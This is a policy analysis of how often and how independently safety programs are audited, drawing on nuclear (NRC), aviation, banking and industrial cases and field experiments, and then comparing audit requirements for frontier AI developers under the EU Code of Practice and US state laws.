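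For physical security, the most explicit instructions apply to plants that are under construction or restarting after a permanent shutdown. Under NRC's *Security Organization, Management Effectiveness, Program Reviews and Audits* (2024), inspectors obtain the licensee's schedule for reviewing each element and check that none goes more than 24 months without review. They also request the report sent to management and a sample of reviews that followed changes in staff, procedures, equipment or facilities. They then check that the findings reached the corrective action program and that the licensee acted to prevent a repeat. The procedure allots about 26 hours for this work and for inspecting the security organization itself. An auditor at an operating plant could use it as a checklist and add an item on independence, which the procedure covers only through a general instruction to confirm compliance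 with 73.55(m).

### What a breach costs the licensee

The NRC rates breaches on two scales. Most inspection findings at reactors get a color for their safety significance: Green for very low, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high. The second scale uses severity levels, from IV (least serious) to I (most serious). The agency applies it mainly to breaches whose seriousness isn't fully reflected in their safety significance, such as willful violations or obstruction of the NRC's oversight.

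NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* counts Severity Levels I to III and ratings of White or higher as *escalated* enforcement. Everything at Level IV or Green is non-escalated, according to NRC's *Enforcement Program*, and many of those breaches become *non-cited violations*. The inspector records a non-cited violation in the inspection report, and the licensee enters it in its corrective action program and fixes it. The licensee pays no fine and does not have to send a formal reply.

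A late emergency-plan review would probably end up there. The NRC treats four of its planning standards as risk-significant: event classification, public notification, dose assessment and off-site protective action. Paragraph 50.54(t) is not among them. In the 2003 edition of the same guidance, the NRC lists it with other regulations and adds that a Green finding "does not mean that the performance is acceptable" (NRC). In the 1999 rule, the agency also expected non-willful breaches to be Level IV.

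The leniency that the NRC promised in 1999 would hardly help a licensee that let 24 months pass without a review. The agency meant it for difficult judgments about which changes could harm a program, and whether 24 months have passed is not a difficult judgment. A manager who knowingly skipped a review to save money would have acted willfully, which could raise the severity level of the violation.

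Few breaches of any kind are rated above the lowest categories. Tabirian reports in *NRC's 2015 Security Inspections Yield Mostly Low-Significance Findings* that 136 of that year's 138 security inspection findings were in those categories. In 2018 the NRC imposed 12 civil penalties across all the industries it regulates, totaling $489,500, an average of about $41,000. It issued another 31 escalated notices without a penalty.

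Late audits therefore leave little public trace. The NRC's lists of escalated actions omit low-rated breaches, and the details of security inspections are mostly confidential. The following cases are not about missed audits, but they indicate when the NRC reacts more strongly to the kinds of failure that follow-up should prevent:

- **Wolf Creek, Kansas.** During an exercise on November 5, 2013, inspectors found that the plant had not corrected a known error in the software that estimates radiation doses off the site. The NRC issued a White finding on July 2, 2014 (Power Magazine's *NRC Issues Safety Finding to Wolf Creek Nuclear Plant* (2014)).
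- **Farley, Alabama.** The operator failed to identify and correct a badly installed oil coupling that disabled an emergency diesel generator. It received a notice of violation with a White finding on October 19, 2023, as NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* records.
- **Hatch, Georgia.** On August 27, 2024, the NRC issued a Severity Level III notice because the plant had kept incomplete or inaccurate records of radiation surveys and had not made reasonable surveys.

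Wolf Creek's known error affected dose assessment, one of the four risk-significant standards. An open audit finding on that subject could have much worse consequences for a licensee than a late audit, because a White finding brings extra inspection. Hatch is relevant because the NRC requires licensees to keep complete and accurate records, including records of audits. A manager who backdates a report to hide a missed deadline is therefore probably turning a minor violation into a serious one.

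Chemical plants face larger maximum fines. In 2025, OSHA could impose up to $16,550 for a serious violation and ten times as much for a willful or repeated one. Its process-safety standard is also more specific than 50.54(t) about follow-up. The employer must promptly determine and document a response to each audit finding, document the correction, and keep the two most recent audit reports. Because the retention rule is based on the number of reports rather than their age, the employer must keep earlier reports even if the next audit is late.

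Enforcing the duty to respond has proved harder. One item in OSHA's citation of Delek Refining was for failing to respond promptly to audit findings at its refinery in Tyler, Texas. In *Delek Refining v. OSHRC* (2016), a federal appeals court threw out the item because OSHA must issue a citation within six months of a violation. The court held that the violation occurred when the company failed to respond promptly and did not continue while the finding stayed open. In the states that court covers, an employer that ignores a finding for long enough may therefore escape a citation for doing so, though OSHA can still cite the hazard itself. Regulators should write the duty so that each further day a finding stays open is a violation.

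Offshore operators have less chance to hide a neglected audit. They must send the audit report and their plan for correcting deficiencies to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, the federal offshore regulator, within 60 days of completing the audit. If no report arrives, the bureau can tell something is wrong without sending anyone to the platform. It can fine an operator and, in the worst case, disqualify it from operating in federal waters. The NRC could easily copy the reporting part by requiring a one-page notice with the dates of the last review and the names and employers of the reviewers. The full report, which might reveal weaknesses to an attacker, could stay at the plant.

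### Permission to be late

A licensee that expects to miss a deadline can ask for an exemption. Licensees made many such requests because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the best-documented ones concerned exercises and training, not audits. The NRC expected plants that postponed an emergency exercise in 2020 to make a reasonable effort to reschedule it within the year. If they could not, they had to request an exemption to hold it later. The agency justified one group of such exemptions partly by noting that staff were qualified and that substitute measures would maintain their skills (Federal Register (2021)).

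The extensions had end dates. RadWaste Monitor (2020) reported that security staff at Trojan, a spent fuel storage site in Oregon, could postpone their yearly physical requalification until December 31, 2020, or 90 days after the public health emergency ended, whichever came first. For holders of radioactive materials, exemptions from some Part 37 requirements lasted 30, 90 or 120 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Guidance on Regulatory Relief from Part 37 Security Requirements* (2020).

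An audit exemption should meet at least the same conditions, and postponing a whole audit is harder to justify than postponing an exercise. Auditors can read training records and interview people from home, whereas an exercise needs dozens of people in the same rooms. A reasonable request would cover only the parts that require someone on site, and would include a final date and the name of whoever will monitor those parts in the meantime. The auditors should write the request or at least comment on it, because the accountable manager may welcome the delay.

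### Fewer inspection hours in 2026

The NRC's staff proposed cutting inspection hours from 2,018 a year to 1,245 by dropping some procedures and taking smaller samples under others, Nuclear News reported in February. The cuts would affect areas including emergency preparedness and *problem identification and resolution*. In the second, inspectors examine how well a licensee finds and fixes its own problems, including whether it tracks long-standing unresolved ones (NRC). The staff argued that the changes reflected risk and the industry's operating record, and would make oversight more efficient, as the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and a presidential order required.

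It is unclear how much of the 1,245-hour plan the commissioners have adopted, but the agency reissued eight emergency-preparedness procedures on July 1 under the same law and order. The procedure that covers audits now lists a range of 9 to 11 hours, where it previously listed 9 to 15.

Security inspection has changed more. On April 3 the commissioners approved a program that uses about half the resources of the old one, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). The agency is retiring eight procedures, including those for access authorization, access control and fitness for duty, and moving their most significant parts into two new ones. Cybersecurity inspections will take place every three years instead of every two. After 2028, licensees will run the mock attacks that test a plant's defenses, and NRC staff will observe,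 according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC will still choose the target inside the plant.

The agency's main reason is that inspectors should judge a plant's overall security by watching its most important activities rather than checking a list of separate requirements. This reasoning has some merit, since an inspector who watches guards search a truck may learn more than one who spends the same hour confirming that a procedure has the right signature. The agency also cites 25 years of experience. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that licensees know their own facilities better than the agency does, so their involvement will make the mock attacks more realistic.

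But an audit program consists mostly of records, and an inspector who watches a gate in operation will not learn from this that its auditor used to run it. Fewer inspection hours make internal audits more important and also make it less likely that anyone outside the company will notice a bad one. If an inspector has an even chance of recognizing a compromised cybersecurity audit on each visit, then by the earlier formula the problem would last 36 months on average with inspections every two years and 54 months with inspections every three.

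The inspections may also need improvement. In June the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026), the agency's internal watchdog, made nine recommendations to improve the effectiveness, consistency and efficiency of cybersecurity inspections. The NRC had by then completed two cycles since 2022. Better inspections could partly make up for less frequent ones, but it would have been safer to make the improvements first and lengthen the interval once they had worked.

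Older evidence suggests that plants do not always find their own faults. In a report on nuclear safety in 2012, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group that often criticizes the NRC, noted that many of that year's near-misses involved problems that had existed for years or even decades. The owners' tests and inspections should have caught these problems, and the group wanted the NRC to make owners work out why they had not. This is weak evidence about current plants, and it concerns tests and inspections more than audits, but the recommendation is still a good one. Whenever an NRC inspector finds a significant fault, the licensee should ask why its last audit missed it.

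The answers would also help settle whether the 2026 cuts are safe. NRC reports already distinguish problems that inspectors identified from those that revealed themselves, for example when equipment failed. In one report from 2013, the NRC attributed 29 of 30 Green findings to its own inspectors, but that isn't a fair measure of the plant's auditors, because reports list separately many of the problems that licensees find. A better measure would be the number of faults inspectors find per hour of inspection in areas that auditors examined within the previous year. If this rate stays low as inspection hours fall, the NRC's confidence in licensees will look justified. If it rises, or if inspectors spend too little time in those areas to tell, the agency should restore some of the hours.

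## How internal audits have failed, and what experiments show

On March 6, 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were removing a repair machine from a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped over. Boric acid had eaten away the surrounding steel that would have held it in place, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. The cavity went through the full 6.63 inches of the vessel's lid, or head, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the cooling water at that spot. The lining was not designed for that purpose. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* notes that the workers found the cavity by chance.

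*Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes the corrosion of the plant's reactor vessel head as the most serious safety issue for US commercial nuclear power since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Yet the plant had quality auditors, a program for dealing with boric acid, and NRC inspectors on site.

### Davis-Besse: auditors who praised the cleaning

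Operators add boric acid to cooling water to help control the reactor. If the water leaks and evaporates, the acid stays behind and can corrode steel, as the NRC explains. During the plant's refueling outage in 2000, the NRC's resident inspector was shown rust and boric acid on the head. Workers then washed the head but left some of the deposits. In their report on the outage, the plant's quality auditors praised the engineers' persistence in getting the head thoroughly clean.

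The main failure was probably a lack of competence. A structure above the reactor vessel head left only small inspection openings, and the plant had repeatedly postponed cutting larger ones. To know that the head was clean, an auditor had to ask whether anyone had seen bare steel around every nozzle. In *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (2002), a presentation to the NRC, the operator, FirstEnergy, similarly blamed the failure to detect the leak on inadequate inspection of the head.

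Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff knew nozzles of this kind would eventually crack, but expected the problem to appear elsewhere first because their plant was fairly new. That belief also gave them a reason not to look harder, and an auditor from the same plant could easily share it without any conflict of interest.

More frequent audits would have done little to help. Staff could examine the head only during a shutdown, roughly every two years, so a quarterly auditor would have kept reading the same overly favorable records. But a late inspection did play a part. In 2001 the NRC asked plants with vulnerable nozzles to inspect them by the end of the year, and FirstEnergy persuaded the agency to let Davis-Besse run until February 16, 2002. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections, and it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid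 prosecution. An auditor with no stake in the outage schedule could have checked the company's claims against the inspection videos before those claims went to the NRC.

Follow-up failed as well. For several years, boric acid kept clogging the air coolers inside the reactor building, and rust-colored particles kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors. Technicians repeatedly cleaned the coolers and at times changed the filters every day or two. Each job looked complete in the maintenance records, but anyone who counted the repeats, even an outsider, would have asked where the acid and rust were coming from.

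It is harder to say whether the auditors lacked independence. FirstEnergy later appointed a vice president for oversight who reported to the head of its nuclear business instead of the site's managers, so it evidently thought the old arrangement was too weak. But even an auditor who reported to the board would have needed to inspect the steel. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the company had dealt with its organizational problems.

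### Boeing: checking the employer's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some Boeing employees, called unit members, to certify on its behalf that designs and aircraft meet its rules. They must do this independently of Boeing, even though Boeing pays them. Internal auditors face the same conflict, but it is stronger for unit members because their decisions can delay the delivery of an aircraft.

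In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of employees in this role said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A House committee made the figures public in 2020, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. That year, the FAA also accused Boeing managers in South Carolina of interfering with unit members. Boeing paid $1.21 million in 2021 to settle that case and another.

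Congress ordered an outside review, and the FAA published the panel's report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, in February 2024. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analyzed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. By then Boeing had moved the office that administers unit members away from the design engineers and business units, and had appointed an ombudsperson to advise them. The panel concluded that the reorganization gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere. However, managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs first.

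Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The interviews may therefore understate the pressure, although the panel does not say so.

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). A year later it proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the unit member had decided that the aircraft did not comply. If the allegation is right, unit members still faced pressure after the reorganization.

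Later in September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some final airworthiness certificates for 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. Alternating is sensible because it allows their inspections to be compared. If the FAA's inspectors keep finding more defects in their weeks than Boeing's unit members find in theirs, the likely reason is a difference in competence or independence.

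At Boeing the weak point was independence, specifically control over unit members' pay and jobs. Frequency was not the problem, since unit members check work as it happens. The 2016 survey was a sign of the problem, and although it was not public, a director or an FAA official could have asked for it two years before the first crash. Follow-up was also poor. Boeing promised in a 2015 settlement with the FAA to improve its compliance systems, and in 2021 it paid $5.4 million for breaking that agreement.

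### Wells Fargo: the audit that left out sales practices

Internal auditors at Wells Fargo knew about the bank's sales abuses for years without testing the controls that should have prevented them. Thousands of employees, under pressure to meet sales goals, opened accounts that customers had not authorized. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gives the most detailed account of the auditors' part in its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025).

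In January 2013 Paul McLinko, the audit director for the retail bank, learned that the head of investigations still considered sales abuses his "#1 concern". Investigators recorded 822 violations at the retail bank in the quarter ending in June. In November McLinko received a notice about 177 bankers suspected of faking deposits into new accounts, 30 of whom had already lost their jobs. The chief auditor, David Julian, received regular reports on the abuses and read the *Los Angeles Times* articles that made them public that autumn.

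Yet from 2014 to 2016 the department planned only one audit that would have tested sales practices in the branches, and in October 2015 McLinko approved dropping sales practices from it. The board's audit committee didn't hear about the change. Reports in July 2015, November 2015 and February 2016 listed the audit's focus as account opening and sales practices. After McLinko told Julian about the change in March 2016, a later report said only that the focus "was account opening".

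According to the OCC, Julian also told the board's risk committee in May 2015 that his staff had done several audits in this area and found nothing systemic. That October, the department rated the retail bank's management of sales practices as "needs improvement" but did not share the rating outside the department.

The department was formally independent, since Julian reported to the chair of the board's audit committee, as the IIA recommends. But McLinko told his staff that he wanted the retail bank's managers to see auditors more as partners, and he promised those managers that a particular audit issue would not surprise them in a committee report. The retail bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, edited a draft audit report, and her changes appeared in the final version.

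The bank also failed to audit its branch controls often enough, though a chart of completed audits would not have shown this. Its policy called for auditing high-risk units or processes at least every two years. The OCC accepted a 2013 audit of the team that oversaw sales conduct as enough for that year, but nobody tested the branch controls in the next three years. Auditors worked instead on telephone sales, online sales and "business monitoring", which meant following a unit's risks without testing its controls. Julian testified that the 2016 strategy for sales practices included 100,000 hours of audit work. That strategy did not cover account opening in the branches.

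An outside reader comparing the committee reports could have noticed that a subject in the plan was missing from the results, which needed an explanation. Directors should also have been worried that the auditors kept rating most controls as effective while the bank was dismissing people for sales misconduct. It dismissed 5,300 over five years, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

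The OCC settled its cases against the individual auditors for far less than it had first sought. In January 2020 it sought $2 million from Julian and $500,000 from McLinko. After a 38-day hearing, the acting comptroller imposed penalties of $7 million and $1.5 million in January 2025. Both men appealed, and in April the agency settled for $100,000 and $50,000, along with personal cease-and-desist orders (OCC, 2025). Russ Anderson, who faced a $10 million penalty, settled on October 22, 2025 without having to pay one. *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (Orrick, 2025) reports that her consent order replaced the earlier orders.

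The settlements ended the appeals before a federal court could judge the evidence, so the January 2025 findings remain one agency's view. Julian disputes them, and in American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, he accuses the OCC of using him to distract from its own poor supervision. He has some support from an OCC examiner, who wrote in May 2015 that management was the issue and that blaming audit gave managers a "free ride". The examiner was right that managers set the sales goals. But for anyone designing an audit, the most important fact is that Julian himself wrote in September 2016 that he didn't think his department had tested for this activity in the retail bank.

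The cases are a weak financial deterrent for other auditors because the two men paid less than 2% of the original penalties and the bank's insurance covered their legal bills. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) did not end its own 2018 enforcement action until March, after the bank completed two outside reviews of its governance and risk management.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Investigators usually study audits after something has gone wrong, so cases like these cannot show how often similar arrangements work. Experiments can provide better evidence, although most concern outside auditors or government inspectors.

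*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the best audit experiment, which took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a different system and left the other 240 under the old one. For two years, the 233 plants had randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

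Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59% actually did. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. Plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

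These results give a rough estimate of the detection rate *d* in the earlier formula. If every violation the old auditors reported was real, they caught at most 7 of 59, or 12%. With yearly audits, a fault would then last almost eight years on average. Cutting the false passes by 80% would raise *d* to about 82% and shorten the average fault to less than nine months, a reduction that no realistic change in the audit interval could match.

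Internal auditors work under different conditions from the auditors in the Gujarat experiment. Someone else can repeat a pollution reading more easily than a judgment about training or badge procedures. The Gujarat auditors also worked for outside firms that competed for customers. The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the results all at once, so it doesn't show which change an organization could safely leave out. Repeating a sample of the auditor's tests is probably the easiest part to copy inside a company.

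Newer studies support parts of the result. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) studied China's automation of air-quality monitoring, which local officials had previously been able to tamper with. Reported levels of one major pollutant rose by 35% after the change. This is a good reason for auditors to take data directly from equipment where they can, instead of asking the accountable manager for a summary.

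### What more frequent checks achieve

A second experiment in Gujarat came close to testing frequency alone. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the state regulator to double the inspection rate at about half of 960 plants, but compliance rose only slightly.

One reason was that the extra inspections went to randomly chosen plants. When the regulator's staff chose for themselves, they visited plants they suspected, and the researchers estimate that these visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. Another reason was that the regulator mostly reserved its penalties for extreme violators, so a moderate polluter could be caught twice as often and still face little consequence. If nobody acts on a finding, auditing more often produces more reports of the same fault.

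American workplace inspections have had clearer benefits. Because California's safety regulator chooses some workplaces in dangerous industries at random, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) could compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. It reports 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs after an inspection.

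The same three researchers later found a similar effect in a federal program. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they estimate that a randomly assigned inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. Li and Singleton used a different method to study the same program in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (2019). They found that one type of injury became less common in the year after an inspection, but they found no effect after that.

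These studies compare inspection with no inspection, so they give little evidence on whether to inspect every 12 or every 24 months. If the benefit of an inspection lasts five years, a second visit after one year will probably add less than the first, but if it lasts only one year, a 24-month interval leaves a year without it. *The Role of Inspection Sequence in Compliance* (Ko, Mendeloff and Gray, 2010) reports that the number of violations fell by 28% to 48% between the first and second federal inspections, but changed much less afterwards. This fits the rules that require an early first review of a new program and allow longer intervals later. However, the study was not an experiment, and inspectors could also have cited fewer violations because they had become used to the site.

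Inspectors can also impose fines, which internal auditors cannot. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Regulatory Enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. The nearest substitute for a fine in an internal audit is a senior executive who will hold the accountable manager to the deadline for each finding. Without such an executive, an internal audit will probably achieve less than the California results suggest.

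Certainty about being audited can also matter. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Some villages were told in advance that government auditors would definitely check their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. The certain audit reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, but it also led officials to give more project jobs to relatives, which was harder for auditors to object to. A manager who knows what an audit will cover can likewise improve those items and neglect the rest, so it is worth announcing an audit without revealing all of its tests.

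### Familiar auditors and new ones

An auditor who returns to the same place knows it better but may have stopped noticing things. In the supply-chain study, Short, Toffel and Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the factory before. Teams with less experience or less training also reported fewer, so replacing a familiar expert with a new beginner could make an audit worse. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) found that inspection results at medical-device plants predicted later product recalls less well when the same federal investigator kept returning.

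Research on financial audits is less favorable to rotation. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client than in the middle years, and found no increase after long relationships. A new firm needs time to learn how the client's business works. Companies with something to hide may also change auditors more often, which would exaggerate the effect.

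Changing the lead auditor while keeping the firm may avoid much of this cost. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, used Chinese data on the corrections that auditors made to companies' accounts before publication. Corrections were more common in a new lead auditor's first year and in the departing one's last year, when the departing auditor knew that a successor would soon read the files. An organization could get some of this benefit by having a second auditor review the working papers after every audit, even if the lead stays the same.

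Few studies examine internal auditors themselves. *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) found less reliable accounts at companies that used internal audit as a temporary post on the way to management, probably because such auditors have less experience and may soon work for the managers they audit. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2015) found less misconduct by managers where internal auditors were more competent and objective. Neither study assigned auditors at random, and a well-run company may have both good auditors and honest managers.

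### Audits of paperwork

A competent, independent auditor can still miss a hazard by auditing the documents that describe its controls rather than the controls themselves. In September 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and injured eight. About six months earlier, a team from Esso's parent company, Exxon, had assessed the plant's safety management system and reported favorably on it. A royal commission later found that the plant had never done an important hazard study planned years before, and that operators did not understand the danger that led to the explosion. The assessment had revealed neither problem. The team came from outside the plant and had visited recently, so a stricter rule on independence or frequency would not have changed the result.

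*Audit Masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examined the corrective actions that followed a set of safety audits and found that most dealt with documents or minor physical defects, and few with serious hazards. Longford may be typical in this respect. Paperwork is easy to check and fix, so findings about it can be closed on time. A board that counts closed findings would conclude that the program is working well, even if it rarely addresses serious hazards.

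An audit manager can look for this problem by sorting last year's findings into those that changed a document and those that changed equipment, staffing or what people do. If nearly all of them changed documents, the next audit should spend more of its time on physical tests. At Davis-Besse, that would have meant asking for pictures of the steel around each nozzle.

Auditors who are distant from the work may not know where problems are likely, and the second Gujarat experiment helps to measure this disadvantage. The regulator's staff knew which plants to suspect, but the random visits did not use that knowledge. Internal auditors can use such knowledge without giving up independence. They could ask the people who run a control where they would expect it to fail, test those places first, and then choose the rest of the sample themselves. They need to choose the rest because a security manager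 can steer them away from a problem by suggesting enough other places to look.

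## What AI laws and company policies require now

In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The European Union's voluntary code calls for developers to have an internal audit function or something equivalent, but it sets no audit frequency. California and New York mostly rely on developers to check themselves, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September has no sanctions. A nuclear plant must have people who are independent of its security program's managers review every element of the program within a fixed time, but none of these texts requires AI developers to do the equivalent.

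### What "independent review" can mean

If an AI developer says its safety policy "undergoes regular independent review", it could mean several things. A committee of managers may reread the policy every year, which is a self-assessment. An outside laboratory may have tested the latest model for two weeks before its release, or an accounting firm may have certified the security of the company's computers. It could also mean that someone who doesn't run the tests checked whether staff had followed the policy, which is the only one of these that is an audit of the evaluation process.

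Audits of developers' organizational controls were the rarest kind in late 2025. Gomez and colleagues noted that developers commissioned outside tests of particular models and obtained security certificates. But the researchers found little evidence that anyone checked developers' wider organizational controls or whether developers followed their own *safety frameworks*. A safety framework is a document describing how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do about the results.

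The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers of the most capable models one way to comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 this year.

| Provision | Kind of check | Who does it, and independent of whom | How often | Who receives the result | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
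| EU Code, Measure 1.3 | Self-assessment of the safety framework | The developer, with no test of independence | Every 12 months, or sooner after certain events | Not stated, but the EU's AI Office receives any updated framework | Fines and other measures under the AI Act |
| EU Code, Measure 8.1 | Internal audit or an equivalent | A head of audit or other "relevant party", with no express test | No number | The board in its supervisory role, or another independent body | Same |
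| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Outside evaluation of a model | Evaluators who don't depend on the developer for money, operations or management | At each full risk assessment, with exceptions | The AI Office, through the model report | Same |
| EU Code, Appendix 4.5 | Outside security review | Reviewers who meet the same test | "Regular", if internal expertise is inadequate | The AI Office, through the model report | Same |
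| California, SB 53 | Self-assessment of the safety framework | The developer, with no test | Yearly | The public, if the framework changes materially | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Self-assessment of the safety framework | The developer, with no test | Yearly | The public, if the framework changes materially | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | External audit | An outside auditor, if neither party has a financial interest in the other | Annually from 2028 | The developer, then the public and two state offices | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
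| White House accord, second layer | Internal check of controls | An internal team, with no test | No number | A board committee | None |
| White House accord, third layer | External audit or evaluation | An "independent" auditor or evaluator | No number | A board committee | None |

### The EU Code

Under Measure 8.1 of the Code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer divides responsibility for the most serious risks among four roles, which closely follow the Three Lines Model. The heads of research and product own the risks, an executive such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors their work, and someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the arrangement is adequate. A board committee oversees the other three roles.

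Under the Code, the chief risk officer must not also be responsible for research or product development. The Code has no matching ban for the person who provides assurance, who needs independence more. A developer can also give the assurance role to "a relevant sub-committee", and nothing in the measure expressly keeps the head of research off it. The AI Office could object that such an appointment isn't "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing the risks. But the developer would learn of the objection only after making the appointment. A one-line test like the one for reactor security would have prevented the dispute.

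The Code is also unclear about whether a developer needs internal auditors. It lists them, "if available", among the levels of the organization that may receive responsibilities. But if a larger developer wants the AI Office to presume it has complied, it must support its head of assurance with "an internal audit function, or equivalent". As Gomez and colleagues point out, the developer decides where this assurance comes from. Smaller companies can rely on their boards to assess the controls periodically, for instance by approving the yearly assessment of the framework.

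In that yearly assessment, the developer judges whether its framework is adequate for its models now and over the next 12 months. It also records every time since the last assessment that it did not follow the framework, explains why, and plans how to prevent more such failures. An auditor would ask much the same questions, but the Code lets the people who run the evaluations answer them, and they may not want to report tests they skipped.

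The 12 months start when the developer places "the model" on the market, which is hard to apply to a company with several models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days. If one company released models at that pace and restarted the 12 months with each release, the yearly assessment would never come due. That can't be the intention, since the Code requires its measures to be interpreted in light of their purpose. The safer reading is that each model has its own 12-month period and the earliest deadline applies.

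An assessment is due earlier if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its framework or its compliance with the framework. Examples include a serious incident, a *near miss* (a serious incident that could have happened but didn't), a safeguard that has become less effective, and a material change in how the company develops models. These triggers are broader than those in the reactor rule because an incident at another developer with a similar model can count. However, the Code sets no deadline in days for finishing the early assessment, and the developer decides whether the grounds exist.

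Developers must update the AI Office more often on individual models. They describe the risks, tests and safeguards in a *model report*, which they must update at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if they will replace it with a more capable one within a month, or if it is no riskier than a model they have already assessed. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples are useful because an official can read what the model did instead of relying on a score.

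The Code also requires outside evaluators to test most new models, unless the developer searches early and can't find any who are qualified. It gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A small laboratory that earned most of its income from one AI company would probably fail this requirement, even if nobody there owned shares in the company.

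Developers must check at least every six months who and what is authorized to access unreleased model parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model). The other checks in the security measures have no firm interval and need only be "regular", "frequent" or "periodic". The NRC has proposed the same six-month interval for some reactors' entry lists.

Outside security reviews are required only "if internal expertise is inadequate". This condition addresses a lack of skill, but a skilled security team can still have a reason to approve its own work. The developer also judges whether its own expertise is adequate, which an inadequate team is badly placed to do.

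Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still comply with the AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways. The European Commission could begin enforcing the rules on August 2, 2026, by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act, it can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

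For a company with revenue of €10 billion, the fine could reach €300 million, far more than any penalty in the American laws. But the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, not just of the Code. A developer without an internal auditor could argue that it manages its risks adequately anyway, so the size of the fine is a poor guide to whether the Commission would penalize a weak audit.

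### California and New York

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer could therefore probably comply by truthfully stating that outsiders test some of its models but nobody outside the safety team checks the testing process.

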